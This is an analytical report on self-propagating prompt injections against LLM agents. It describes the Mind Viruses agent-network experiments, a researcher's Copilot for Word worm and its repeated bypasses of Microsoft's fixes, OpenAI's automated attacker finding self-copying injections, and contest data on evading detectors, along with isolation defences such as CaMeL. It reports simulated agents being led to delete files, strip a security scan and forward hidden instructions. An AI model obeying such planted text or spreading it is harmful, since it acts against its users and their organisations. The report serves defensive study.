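A bias can also spread without any instruction to copy. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which words with no apparent connection to a concept make a model favor it. They planted a bias in one agent and measured it across networks of six agents. The bias weakened as it spread but stayed above its normal level throughout the network. A filter that looks for copy instructions would miss it. However, the weakening suggests that agents pass the bias on poorly, and six agents are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

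### The warning that held

The strongest result against evasion in *Mind Viruses* comes from a one-paragraph warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the end of the default SOUL.md. It tells the agent that some agents carry ideas designed to spread themselves, and to refuse any request to do something and then pass the request on to the next agent. A model wrote the warning in one attempt, and nobody tuned it. The warning completely stopped the existing action prompts. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the prompt from its own file.

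The existing prompts had not been adapted to the warning, so the researchers ran their breeding program again with the warning in place. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, no prompt had spread beyond one hop. In most cases, the first agent failed to convince any other agent. In a few, the second agent carried out the action but refused to pass the prompt on. The best candidate, a new version of the cryptocurrency advertisement, infected about 5% of the agents it met. It used subtler language about spreading and presented the request as practical advice between colleagues.

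This recognition-based defense survived an adaptive attack in which the search had access to every refusal. Most of the filters and hardened prompts in earlier tests did not survive adaptive attacks. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a self-propagating prompt has a weakness that other injections lack. In their experiments, prompts died out unless the request to spread was explicit and central, and the warning describes exactly that request. An attacker who wants an agent to make one bank transfer doesn't need such a request and can disguise the attack as almost anything.

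However, the search was small. The written security rules that Deep and colleagues tested failed only after roughly three times as many attacks as this search tried. The comparison is rough because each candidate prompt in this search had several chances to spread, and spreading over two hops is harder than extracting a secret in one conversation.

The breeding program also had known weaknesses. Even when Haiku agents were not given the warning, it could not find a file-deletion prompt that spread among them. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, found one by testing a candidate, reading the transcripts and revising the prompt. The researchers write that the breeding program was unlikely to produce subtle prompts and that giving it proven jailbreaks might have helped. They did not rule out a prompt that first persuades the agent to ignore its system prompt, including the warning.

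They also ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and models differ a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 resisted without being given a warning, even when the researchers put the prompt in its own SOUL.md. A separate search found no prompt that would spread among Sonnet agents with an otherwise empty file. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to the original prompts. A warning that works on Haiku may work less well on a model that gives its system prompt less weight.

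The experiment also did not measure how often warned agents would refuse legitimate instructions passed on within a company, such as a new file format or a change to a deadline. Frequent refusals would give companies a reason to leave the warning out, as false alarms do with filters.

The 5% candidate shows that selection might favor prompts that make the request to spread less obvious. That change helped the prompt get past the first agent but not the second. At a 5% rate, an infected agent would have to meet more than 20 others to keep R above 1, even if the copies spread as well as the original, which they didn't. The search therefore produced prompts that varied in how well they got around the warning, but no evasive prompt that hosts would copy onward.

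### Copying among strangers

Agents in the virus chain have little to do except talk to each other. To test a busier setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For a prompt to spread, an infected agent had to write a post, and another agent had to read it, save the idea and later write its own post. Neither search method found a prompt that could infect an agent at the second hop, even when the agents had empty SOUL.md files or the payload was harmless.

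When agents reposted a prompt, they mixed it with the many other posts they had read, most of them philosophical. One prompt began as a simple welcoming ritual with clear steps. The agent that adopted it wrote a long reflection on identity and consciousness, in which the steps were barely recognizable. The reposts varied a lot, but too little of the original prompt survived for the next agent to act on.

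The researchers had some success only when they stopped relying on agents to copy the text. They changed the installation script to overwrite the agent's SOUL.md with the infected version. This prompt spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, and did not work on Haiku. Because the script makes an exact copy, agents could reword their public posts without changing the version that passes to the next host. Ordinary malware scanning could still detect the script.

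Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched the real Moltbook, using posts collected up to March 18, 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They narrowed these to about 35,000 using a list of suspicious phrases, and a language model classified about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a self-propagating prompt. The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, the same ten-word sequences or similar meanings.

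Most of the apparent outbreaks came from a few accounts posting repeatedly. The most prominent was an invitation to write in a forum and to include the invitation in every future post. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular intervals, produced the great majority of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions, but the activity died down quickly when the seven accounts stopped, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents who followed the instructions spread them to others.

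One possible exception was a religion for agents called Crustafarianism, whose installation command also replaced an agent's SOUL.md. Activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. But fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents, and the religion was also popular among people, who may have introduced their agents to it.

The Moltbook search is good evidence that no obvious self-propagating prompt spread widely there in that period. It is weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the first step looked for explicit phrases, such as requests to repost a message or overwrite SOUL.md. The later searches looked for posts similar to its results, so they could miss a prompt that was subtly worded from the start.

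## How authors rewrite self-propagating prompts after a fix

The 20-hop chains in *Mind Viruses* show that hosts can alter a prompt without an author's help, but those hosts had no filter to get past. Håkon Måløy, the Norwegian data scientist who wrote the Word worm that Joos reported, spent almost five months rewriting it as Microsoft tried to block it.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy hid his prompt in a Word document as small white text on a white background. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Copilot for Word strips formatting before it passes text to the model, so the model receives instructions that a person can't see. The prompt told Copilot to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report. It also told Copilot to copy the prompt into the new document and hide it there, on the pretext of tracking sources and keeping the text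 readable. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Copilot did both without telling the user.

The new document could then infect the next one, even after the original file was gone. Users didn't have to attach an infected file, because Copilot could find one while searching their OneDrive for relevant material. But The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that the worm doesn't spread by itself. Each hop requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is in the model's context, so R depends on how often people build new documents from old ones.

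| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft. |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms it. |
| Early April | Microsoft releases a new editing feature that blocks the original wording. Måløy gets a reworded prompt through the same week, and Microsoft opens a second case. |
| July 14 | Microsoft upgrades the model behind Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5. |
| July 15 | Måløy gets an altered prompt through. |
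| July 28 | Måløy publishes his findings, with the attack still working. |

According to Måløy, quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), each fix stopped the specific prompts he had reported, so he had to alter them each time. If the original prompt had been circulating, exact copies of it would have stopped working in early April.

Måløy has withheld the wording of his prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much he changed. A host might have made the same change by accident while copying if he replaced only a few words, but an accidental change would have been much less likely to succeed if he had to find a new pretext for the whole request.

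Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher," but gave no date for a complete fix. Måløy maintains that the underlying weakness has not been fixed. Both can be right, since Microsoft may have blocked every prompt he sent without stopping him from writing new ones that work. Willison (2026), writing the day after the disclosure, noted that no mitigation covered the full class of attack.

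The July bypass may have worked on a newer model than the one Microsoft had just installed. The Next Web reports that the altered prompt worked on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had called one version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its most robust yet against prompt injection. But iTnews and TechRadar write only that Måløy broke the fix "using GPT-5.6," which could also mean the model helped him write the prompt.

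Måløy doubts that a better model can solve the problem by itself. A model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, so, in his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." He compares this to running an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe to run. Antivirus emulators did run untrusted programs, but a separate scanner examined the result. A second model that checks the first doesn't provide the same separation, because it has to read the hostile text too.

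### What a fix achieves even if an author gets around it

Måløy got past Microsoft's first fix within days and its second within a day. Microsoft took about four weeks to stop his original wording and about 14 weeks to stop the next version. In an actual outbreak, those delays would have determined how far each version spread.

Suppose each infected document infects two others, and this takes two weeks. In 14 weeks, one document leads to 254 more (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128). If the fix comes after four weeks, there are only six. The author can release a new version the next day, but it has to start again from the documents the author can plant. Frequent fixes can therefore keep outbreaks small, even if the author soon gets around each one.

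If a host made an evasive change while copying the prompt before the fix, several of the 254 documents might already carry that variant, and those copies would keep spreading without a new release. An author could get the same head start by releasing several versions from the beginning.

Måløy's cooperation makes the defender's task look easier than it would be against a criminal. He sent Microsoft each prompt that worked and gave the company two more weeks after the July bypass. A criminal would keep a working prompt secret, so Microsoft would first have to find it in customers' documents.

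Fixes also don't always reach every host. Måløy found two other weaknesses in Copilot during 2026. One let a web page plant a false memory, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers without their having to do anything. The other let outside emails manipulate Copilot in Outlook, and its fix works only if an organization has turned on a label for external senders. A self-propagating prompt could keep spreading unchanged among organizations that haven't turned on the label.

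Måløy also suggests that Copilot should attach to each document a record of its sources and the model's edits. The record would let investigators trace an infection back through earlier files, though it wouldn't prevent an injection. It could also help them determine whether an author released a new variant or a host's edit produced it, which the text alone may not reveal.

### An automated author

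A language model can also write self-propagating prompts. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to June 27, when OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI trained the attacker to write prompts that get copied. It used the same kinds of goals as in GPT-Red's other training, but also required the injection to make the target repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. Most of the tasks involved connected services such as email and calendars.

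The simplest attack arrived in an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The user had asked the agent to answer the email and book a session. The harmless payload was a rule that replies should be in Spanish. The email also gave a routine-sounding reason for quoting the whole message. The agent replied in Spanish and quoted the message, so its reply carried the injection to the recipient.

The other attacks did more damage. In a spreadsheet task, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A fake note about the state of an earlier session led another agent to remove a security scan from a software build script. In a third case, messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, led an agent away from the user's request through a series of seemingly related reading tasks, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

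In the email and file attacks, both the attacker and the target were research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack attack, GPT-5.5 was the target, and another copy of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the attack. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) also lists code comments among the places where agents copied an injection.

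All the harmful actions took place in simulations, and OpenAI has seen no sign of such an attack in a real incident. Cross also notes that the published examples show only one agent reproducing the injection. In the Slack attack, the "hops" were between messages that a single agent read. Nobody tested whether a second agent would read the copy and repeat it, so the examples provide no estimate of R.

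Morris II copied itself through simulated email assistants in 2024, before OpenAI presented its result as a new type of attack and Willison called Måløy's worm the first he had seen that deliberately copied itself. OpenAI's result is new mainly because an automated attacker could find such prompts once OpenAI made copying one of the attacker's goals. If outsiders can build similar attackers, the supply of new variants won't depend on how many people are willing to write them.

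The disguises may also weaken one of the strongest arguments against evasion, because the warning in *Mind Viruses* relied on prompts asking openly to be passed on. In OpenAI's email attack, the request to copy looks like an ordinary request to quote a message in a reply. Måløy presented copying as a way to keep track of sources. An agent looking for appeals to spread an idea might not recognize either request. The comparison is limited because neither attack was tried against that warning, and the prompts in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade agents in conversation.

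OpenAI has responded by adding self-copying to the goals it uses to train GPT-Red. The company expects future models to be more robust because their training will include such prompts. Måløy's July bypass doesn't test this, since OpenAI had found the problem less than three weeks earlier. The main uncertainty is whether the training will protect models from disguises that GPT-Red hasn't tried, since resistance to its other attacks only partly carried over to new ones.

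An author can also use a search like Zha and Wang's, which looks for prompts that survive paraphrase, to prepare a prompt for changes hosts make in transit, without knowing in advance what they will be.

### Asking the host to reword the prompt

An author could go further and have each host reword the prompt before passing it on. The host would do what the Dark Avenger's engine did for viruses, without the prompt having to carry any code for it. The two prompts in *Mind Viruses* that worked roughly this way either died out or weakened, but their hosts had no filter, so rewording could not help them.

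Criminals have tried a similar approach with ordinary malware. In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompts Google's Gemini model for new code to avoid antivirus software. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour, and its author wanted each rewrite to contain the instructions for producing the next one.

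PROMPTFLUX is better evidence that malware authors want self-rewriting code than that such code works. In the version Google examined most closely, the author had disabled the function that would have replaced the program's code with code written by Gemini. Google judged that the malware was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. The program also depended on access to an outside model, which let Google interfere by disabling accounts and other resources linked to the malware. A self-propagating prompt doesn't need separate access to a model because the host it infects already runs one.

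But a prompt can't encrypt its rewording instruction the way MtE viruses encrypted their engine, because the host has to be able to read the instruction, and a filter on that host can usually read whatever the host can. If the instruction stays the same in every copy, filter makers can search for it. If the host rewords the instruction too, its meaning may eventually be lost. With a 95% chance of surviving each hop, the instruction would still be present after 20 hops in only about 36% of lines of copies.

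A prompt that lost its rewording instruction could still spread as exact copies if it kept its copy instruction. Losing the rewording instruction might even help it where hosts have no filters, since the breeding program in *Mind Viruses* favored exact copying. Filters that block known wordings would remove those exact copies and leave more of the prompts that still ask for rewording. Filters could plausibly favor polymorphic prompts in this way, but only if reworded copies still work.

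Rewording a prompt at every hop also discards wordings that work. Suppose that one rewording in 50 gets past a certain filter and still works. An author can test rewordings privately until one succeeds, then release it, and exact copies will keep passing until the filter changes. If each host rewords the prompt instead, every new version again has a one-in-50 chance, so an infected host would have to reach more than 50 others to keep R above 1. Rewording at every hop therefore works best against weak filters that let many versions through, while an author facing a strong filter is better off finding one good wording and keeping it.

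### Whether copies could have adapted without an author

In the Word case, Måløy did all the reported adapting. The copies had little opportunity to adapt, so the case doesn't show that they can't. Måløy was demonstrating an attack, not tracking thousands of infected documents through a filter change. OpenAI's published examples stop after one agent, so they can't show changes over several hops.

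Copies in the 20-hop chains had room to adapt, but they faced no filter. To show that copies can evade a fix without an author rewriting them, researchers would need to release a prompt among many simulated hosts, add a filter partway through, and check whether any surviving wording arose during copying. They would also need to run the test without the filter, since a wording might spread for some other reason.

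Whether the author or a host changes the prompt matters most once the author stops revising it. Måløy kept working on his prompt from March to July and could check each new wording against the current version of Copilot. If he had released the original in March and then stopped working on it, it could have spread further among hosts with the April fix only if a host changed it in a way that got past the fix, kept the copy instruction and still worked on the next host.

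## What evading detection costs the payload

A reworded prompt that gets past a filter has no effect if the host doesn't follow it. Whether filtering selects for evasive prompts therefore depends on how much function a prompt loses when it is reworded, and on whether it loses the ability to copy itself or only its payload.

### Three chances multiplied

The chance that a self-propagating prompt does everything its author wants on one host is a product of three factors:

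P(success) = P(prompt passes the detector) × P(host copies it, if it passes) × P(host carries out the payload, if both happen)

Only the first two factors affect how well the prompt spreads, because a prompt that has lost its payload can still be copied. Suppose a plain prompt passes a detector 10% of the time and the host copies 60% of the prompts that pass, so the prompt spreads in 6% of attempts. A disguised version passes 90% of the time, but the host copies only 30% of those, so it spreads in 27% of attempts. The disguised prompt spreads 4.5 times as often, even though the host is half as likely to copy it once it passes. The disguise would reduce spread only if the host copied fewer than about 6.7% of the prompts that pass, since 90% of 6.7% is 6%.

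The more plain prompts a detector stops, the more copying a disguised prompt can lose and still spread better than a plain one. If a detector stops half of all plain prompts, a disguise can at most double the chance of passing, so it helps only if it reduces copying by less than half. If a detector stops 99%, a disguise that always passes helps even if it reduces copying by almost 99%.

On hosts without the detector, the disguise only reduces spread, from 60% of attempts to 30% in the example. If the two kinds of host mix evenly, the disguised version spreads more overall only when more than about 59% of hosts have the detector. Spreading more than the plain version is also not enough to sustain an outbreak. At a 27% success rate, an infected host has to reach about four others to keep R above 1.

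The formula is exact if each factor is measured on the prompts that got through the previous step. It gives the wrong result when the average chance of passing comes from one set of texts and the average chance of obedience from another. For example, vague requests may pass easily but rarely work, so multiplying their pass rate by the obedience rate of blunt commands, which may work well but rarely pass, gives a success rate that neither kind of prompt has.

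### Losses at each stage of an email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that provides the best data on this. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant whose user had asked only for a summary or an answer about the mail. To win, an email had to reach the model, get past the defense and make the assistant send a message with exactly the right address and content. In the hardest setup, the content was a profit forecast from another email.

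The contest ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Participants knew which defense they faced and learned which steps each email had completed, but they never saw the assistant's reply. They could retry without penalty.

The first phase had 40 sub-levels, which combined four mailbox setups, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defenses:

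- **Spotlighting**, which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart.
- **Prompt Shield**, Microsoft's commercial text classifier.
- **An LLM judge**, a language model with instructions to flag injections.
- **TaskTracker**, which compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails and flags signs that it has drifted from its task.
- **All of these together.**

The organizers also recorded what the assistant did with emails that a detector had flagged, so flagged and unflagged emails can be compared. Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, 362,000 reached the model.

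| Outcome | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the sending tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Address also correct | 6,100 (3.4%) | 28,600 (15.6%) |
| Content also correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Among emails that reached the model, detected ones were about seven times as likely as undetected ones to do exactly what the attacker wanted. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal. Half of these emails went undetected, and 6.7% of all of them, detected or not, did exactly what the attacker wanted. If the two outcomes were independent, about 3.3% of the emails would have achieved both, but 0.8% did.

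Two features of the data exaggerate the gap. First, spotlighting doesn't flag anything, so the contest counted every email in the eight spotlighting sub-levels as undetected. With long mailboxes, almost no attack on Phi-3 worked under spotlighting, possibly because the model couldn't cope with the formatting. Second, some participants sent harmless emails to probe the detectors. If submissions were spread evenly over the sub-levels, about 72,000 undetected emails faced only spotlighting, and a model's labels suggest that perhaps another 21,000 were not attacks. Even if all 7,200 tool calls came from the remaining 87,000 undetected emails, the rate would be about 8%, still less than half the rate for detected emails.

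But the two columns contain different emails, so the gap doesn't measure how much a disguise weakens an attack. A half-hearted attempt is inconspicuous and ineffective even without a disguise. Measuring the effect of a disguise would require testing the same attack with and without it.

### The cost depends on the detector

After the contest, the organizers ran the detectors on every distinct email that had made the assistant call its tool, even if the address or content was wrong. The table shows the share of these emails each detector caught, and how many emails a team sent on average before its first success in the first phase.

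| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase | Emails before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% | 89 |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

About 40% of the working emails in the first phase, and more than half in the second, got past the text classifier. Only about one in 170 of them got past the judge in the first phase. The values behind the averages in the last column vary widely, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

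TaskTracker is designed to respond to the effect an email has on a model, so a text that pulls the model away from its task tends to be detected. Between the two phases, working emails became harder for the text classifier to catch and easier for TaskTracker. The reason isn't clear, because the organizers had changed several defenses at once and used only the two simpler mailbox setups in the second phase.

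An attacker only has to go through these attempts once, whereas a loss of effectiveness recurs at every host. The attempts can also take little effort. One winning team found an email structure that worked, then had a language model rewrite it, and about one in 10 to 15 rewrites got through.

The defenses were much harder to beat when combined. In the hardest mailbox setup with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat the full combination. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. But on 1,000 emails from the Enron archive, it raised false alarms on 10%, compared with 5% for the judge and none for the text classifier. A company that can't accept that many false alarms may settle for the classifier, which is the easiest of the three to evade.

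### Worse answers after a jailbreak

A disguise can also degrade the work of a model that does obey. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this for jailbreaks. The quality of an answer about bombs is hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics that have known answers. They then jailbroke the models and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

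Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The tax is measured only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The third factor in the product is similar in this respect.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school math by up to 91%, which would take a score of about 94% down to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduced accuracy, but it worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused math problems that the researchers had reworded to involve crime or weapons. PAIR and a related method got it to answer more than 99% of them, and its accuracy fell by no more than 26%.

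Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. An attacker who tests several disguises may therefore find one that works reliably and reduces accuracy only slightly.

These results concern jailbreaks, not prompt injections. An injection may also have to pass a separate detector, and its payload is more often an action than a calculation. The study gives no firm basis for assuming that repeating a text would suffer less than solving a math problem, though that seems likely, because the loss of accuracy didn't rise with difficulty and the rewriting methods reduced accuracy most on the easiest set of math problems.

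A disguise that damages only the payload limits the harm an outbreak does but not its spread. A Morris II prompt that made its hosts list the wrong private details would still reach the next mailbox. It might even spread better, since harmful payloads tend to hinder spread.

The closest estimate of how much evading detection weakens injections against agents comes from the automated search by Ma and colleagues. Its success rate fell by about a sixth when it also used the filter's scores and the reasons for each failure. A search that balanced evasion and persuasion better might have avoided this loss. The search that explicitly rewarded both evasion and effect gives no estimate, because it never got past its detector.

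### Disguises that cost little

Disguising a payload does little to weaken it if the host can still understand it. Contestants in *LLMail-Inject* succeeded with misspelled, scrambled and translated requests, and one team reported that models acted on a command even when a typo had turned it into a different word. Stronger models should be better at understanding disguised requests.

The same ability also helps the defender. A language model that the organizers used to label the submissions decoded an email written entirely in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and correctly described the hidden request. Encoded text is therefore most useful to an attacker when the host can decode it but the detector can't. This may be common, since running a large model as a judge on every email costs much more than running a small classifier.

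Evading detection can weaken a payload just as much on a more capable host. The jailbreak tax was about the same on Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A stronger host may also interpret a disguised request correctly and still refuse it. When the organizers replayed contest emails on other models, the emails triggered the tool 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5.

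Ordinary business language is a more serious problem for defenders, because wording that gets past a detector can also get the host to comply. One successful contest email was written as a chatty note from a colleague in trouble with the boss, who asked whether a promised confirmation had gone out and offered pizza and beer in thanks. It contained no encoding and no order to ignore earlier instructions. The office notes that got past the filters Nasr and colleagues tested were similar.

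Munirathinam ran a detector based on fixed patterns against 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. It caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones without such words. These rates don't show how many of the missed attacks would have worked. In another test, 30 of 50 invented business documents contained paraphrased injections. Several detectors together caught 22 of the 30, but one of them, which had scored perfectly on an earlier synthetic test, caught none on its own.

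Whether plausible wording makes a payload less effective seems to depend on the host. Contestants found that Phi-3 followed direct commands, so a subtle request was somewhat less effective on that model. GPT-4o-mini was harder to attack and usually needed a request that appeared to fit the user's task. On a host like that, a more plausible email can be more likely both to get past a detector and to be obeyed, so selection would favor plausibility even where few hosts have a detector.

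The replays are consistent with this. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed less than 5% of the time on older tests built from fixed templates and 32% of the time on contest emails. GPT-5's failure rate rose from at most 0.2% to 23%. But many contest emails also used fake formatting or other tricks, and the tasks differed, so the whole increase can't be attributed to plausible wording. The LLM judge, which can consider whether a request is meant for the user or the assistant, still caught nearly all the emails that worked.

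### Detectors that look for copying

A self-propagating prompt must also get its own text into the host's output, which gives a detector something to look for that most injections lack. Cohen and colleagues call the Morris II prompts polymorphic because an author can choose among many overrides and payloads, but by their definition the override, the copy instruction and the payload instructions all appear in both the model's input and its output. Their detector compares the two, so a new override doesn't help the prompt evade detection as long as the host copies that override into its output.

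The study's abstract reports perfect detection with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, lower than at the default setting. Cohen and colleagues give a rate of 1.7% for the conference version, where the detector is called DonkeyRail. The detector adds 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds per check, so companies could run it on every draft. Matsuoka points out that such figures hold for the test data used, and the earlier version's tests were static.

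To get past this detector, a prompt has to make each host write a copy that looks different and still works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host asked to copy the prompt exactly succeeds 90% of the time, and the detector stops 99% of those copies. A host asked to reword the prompt produces a working version only 40% of the time, but the detector stops only 20% of those. Exact copying then succeeds in 0.9% of attempts and rewording in 32%. Rewording is therefore far better than exact copying on hosts with the detector, though the prompt still spreads much less than the 90% it would achieve without one. The result depends mostly on the 40% figure, which no study has measured for prompts under this kind of detector.

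An attacker may not need to reword the prompt if copying it looks legitimate. Output also resembles input when people quote emails in replies or build new documents from old ones. OpenAI's automated attacker exploited this by instructing an agent to quote the whole message in its reply. A company that got too many false alarms from quoted text might exempt it from the check, and a prompt that spreads through quotation could then copy itself exactly without triggering an alarm.

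Defenders can also make rewording less useful. For the second phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a blocklist that covers paraphrases of known attacks. A language model paraphrases each sentence on the list, and the software measures how far the paraphrases are from the original in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then blocks any new sentence within that distance of the original. Each listed sentence has its own limit, because some can be reworded more than others without losing their meaning.

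A filter maker could do the same with one captured copy of a self-propagating prompt. Variants would then have to differ more from the original than an ordinary paraphrase does, which makes them more likely to lose the copy instruction. The method's statistical guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same source, not those of an attacker trying to evade it. The organizers also can't say how much the blocklist contributed to the lower success rate in the second phase.

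When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed the conspicuous, recurring language about consciousness and resonance from their prompts, most of the harmful ideologies became less effective, but the action prompts did not clearly do so. This is the closest thing to a controlled test on self-propagating prompts, but no detector was screening for that language, and the prompts still contained an explicit request to be passed on.

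## Defenses that isolate untrusted text, and what they would select for

Rewording doesn't help a prompt against a defense that limits what a deceived agent can do, such as the output filter that Deep and colleagues failed to beat. But the prompt can still pass through a protected agent, and the next agent may have no such limits.

### From two models to CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

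Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2 and shows to the user. The privileged model receives the two names but not the text stored under them, so an instruction in the email to delete the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

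An attacker can still tamper with the data. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

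1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, it calls the quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted.
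4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against the labels. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In Bob's case, the address comes from the notes, so it is untrusted. The policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already known.

CaMeL's developers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. Outside text can't add a tool call to the plan, but it can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. The developers also claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. They don't claim that it solves prompt injection in general, because users have to write and maintain the policies.

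The share of tasks such a system completes depends heavily on the model. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another system that constrains an agent's actions, on AgentDojo. Without an attack, the agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks across nine combinations of system and model. The researchers' automated search for attacks succeeded in at most 4.4% of cases, far less often than against the detector PIGuard.

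The policies matter as much as the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without them. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks. In one task, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planner wrote a program with an option for each tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools the program called.

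### Other ways to isolate

FIDES, a Microsoft system, also labels data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one label for integrity (whether the data is trustworthy) and one for confidentiality (who may see it). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies FIDES and CaMeL as versions of Willison's two-model pattern.

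Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets its planner choose actions one at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if seeing the result would restrict what the planner may do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Under those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, injections succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES.

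Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs, including the two-model pattern and CaMeL's written program:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside.
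- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns something very limited, such as whether it is an invoice.
- **Two models.** One model plans and a second, without tools, reads.
- **Code, then execute.** The plan is a program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimization.** The system removes the user's own prompt before the model writes its answer, in case that prompt contains an injection.

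These designs differ in how much outside text they let through. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a self-propagating prompt, but the body of an email can easily hold one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or some other reliable check.

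The rule protects against data theft better than against self-propagating prompts. A self-propagating prompt with no payload needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and sends messages. The rule permits such an agent if it has no access to private data. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't cover.

### One email through a protected assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant built on CaMeL to summarize the day's email and send the summary to three colleagues. One email contains a self-propagating prompt, with instructions for the assistant to repeat the prompt in everything it writes and forward it to the whole address book.

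The planner has already written its program, which fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them and sends the result to the three colleagues. The quarantined model reads the prompt and may obey it. The model can't send email, so the attempt to reach the whole address book fails, but the model can include the prompt in the summary. The interpreter labels the summary untrusted and checks the policy before sending it. If the policy depends only on the recipients, whom the user chose, the summary goes out with the prompt inside.

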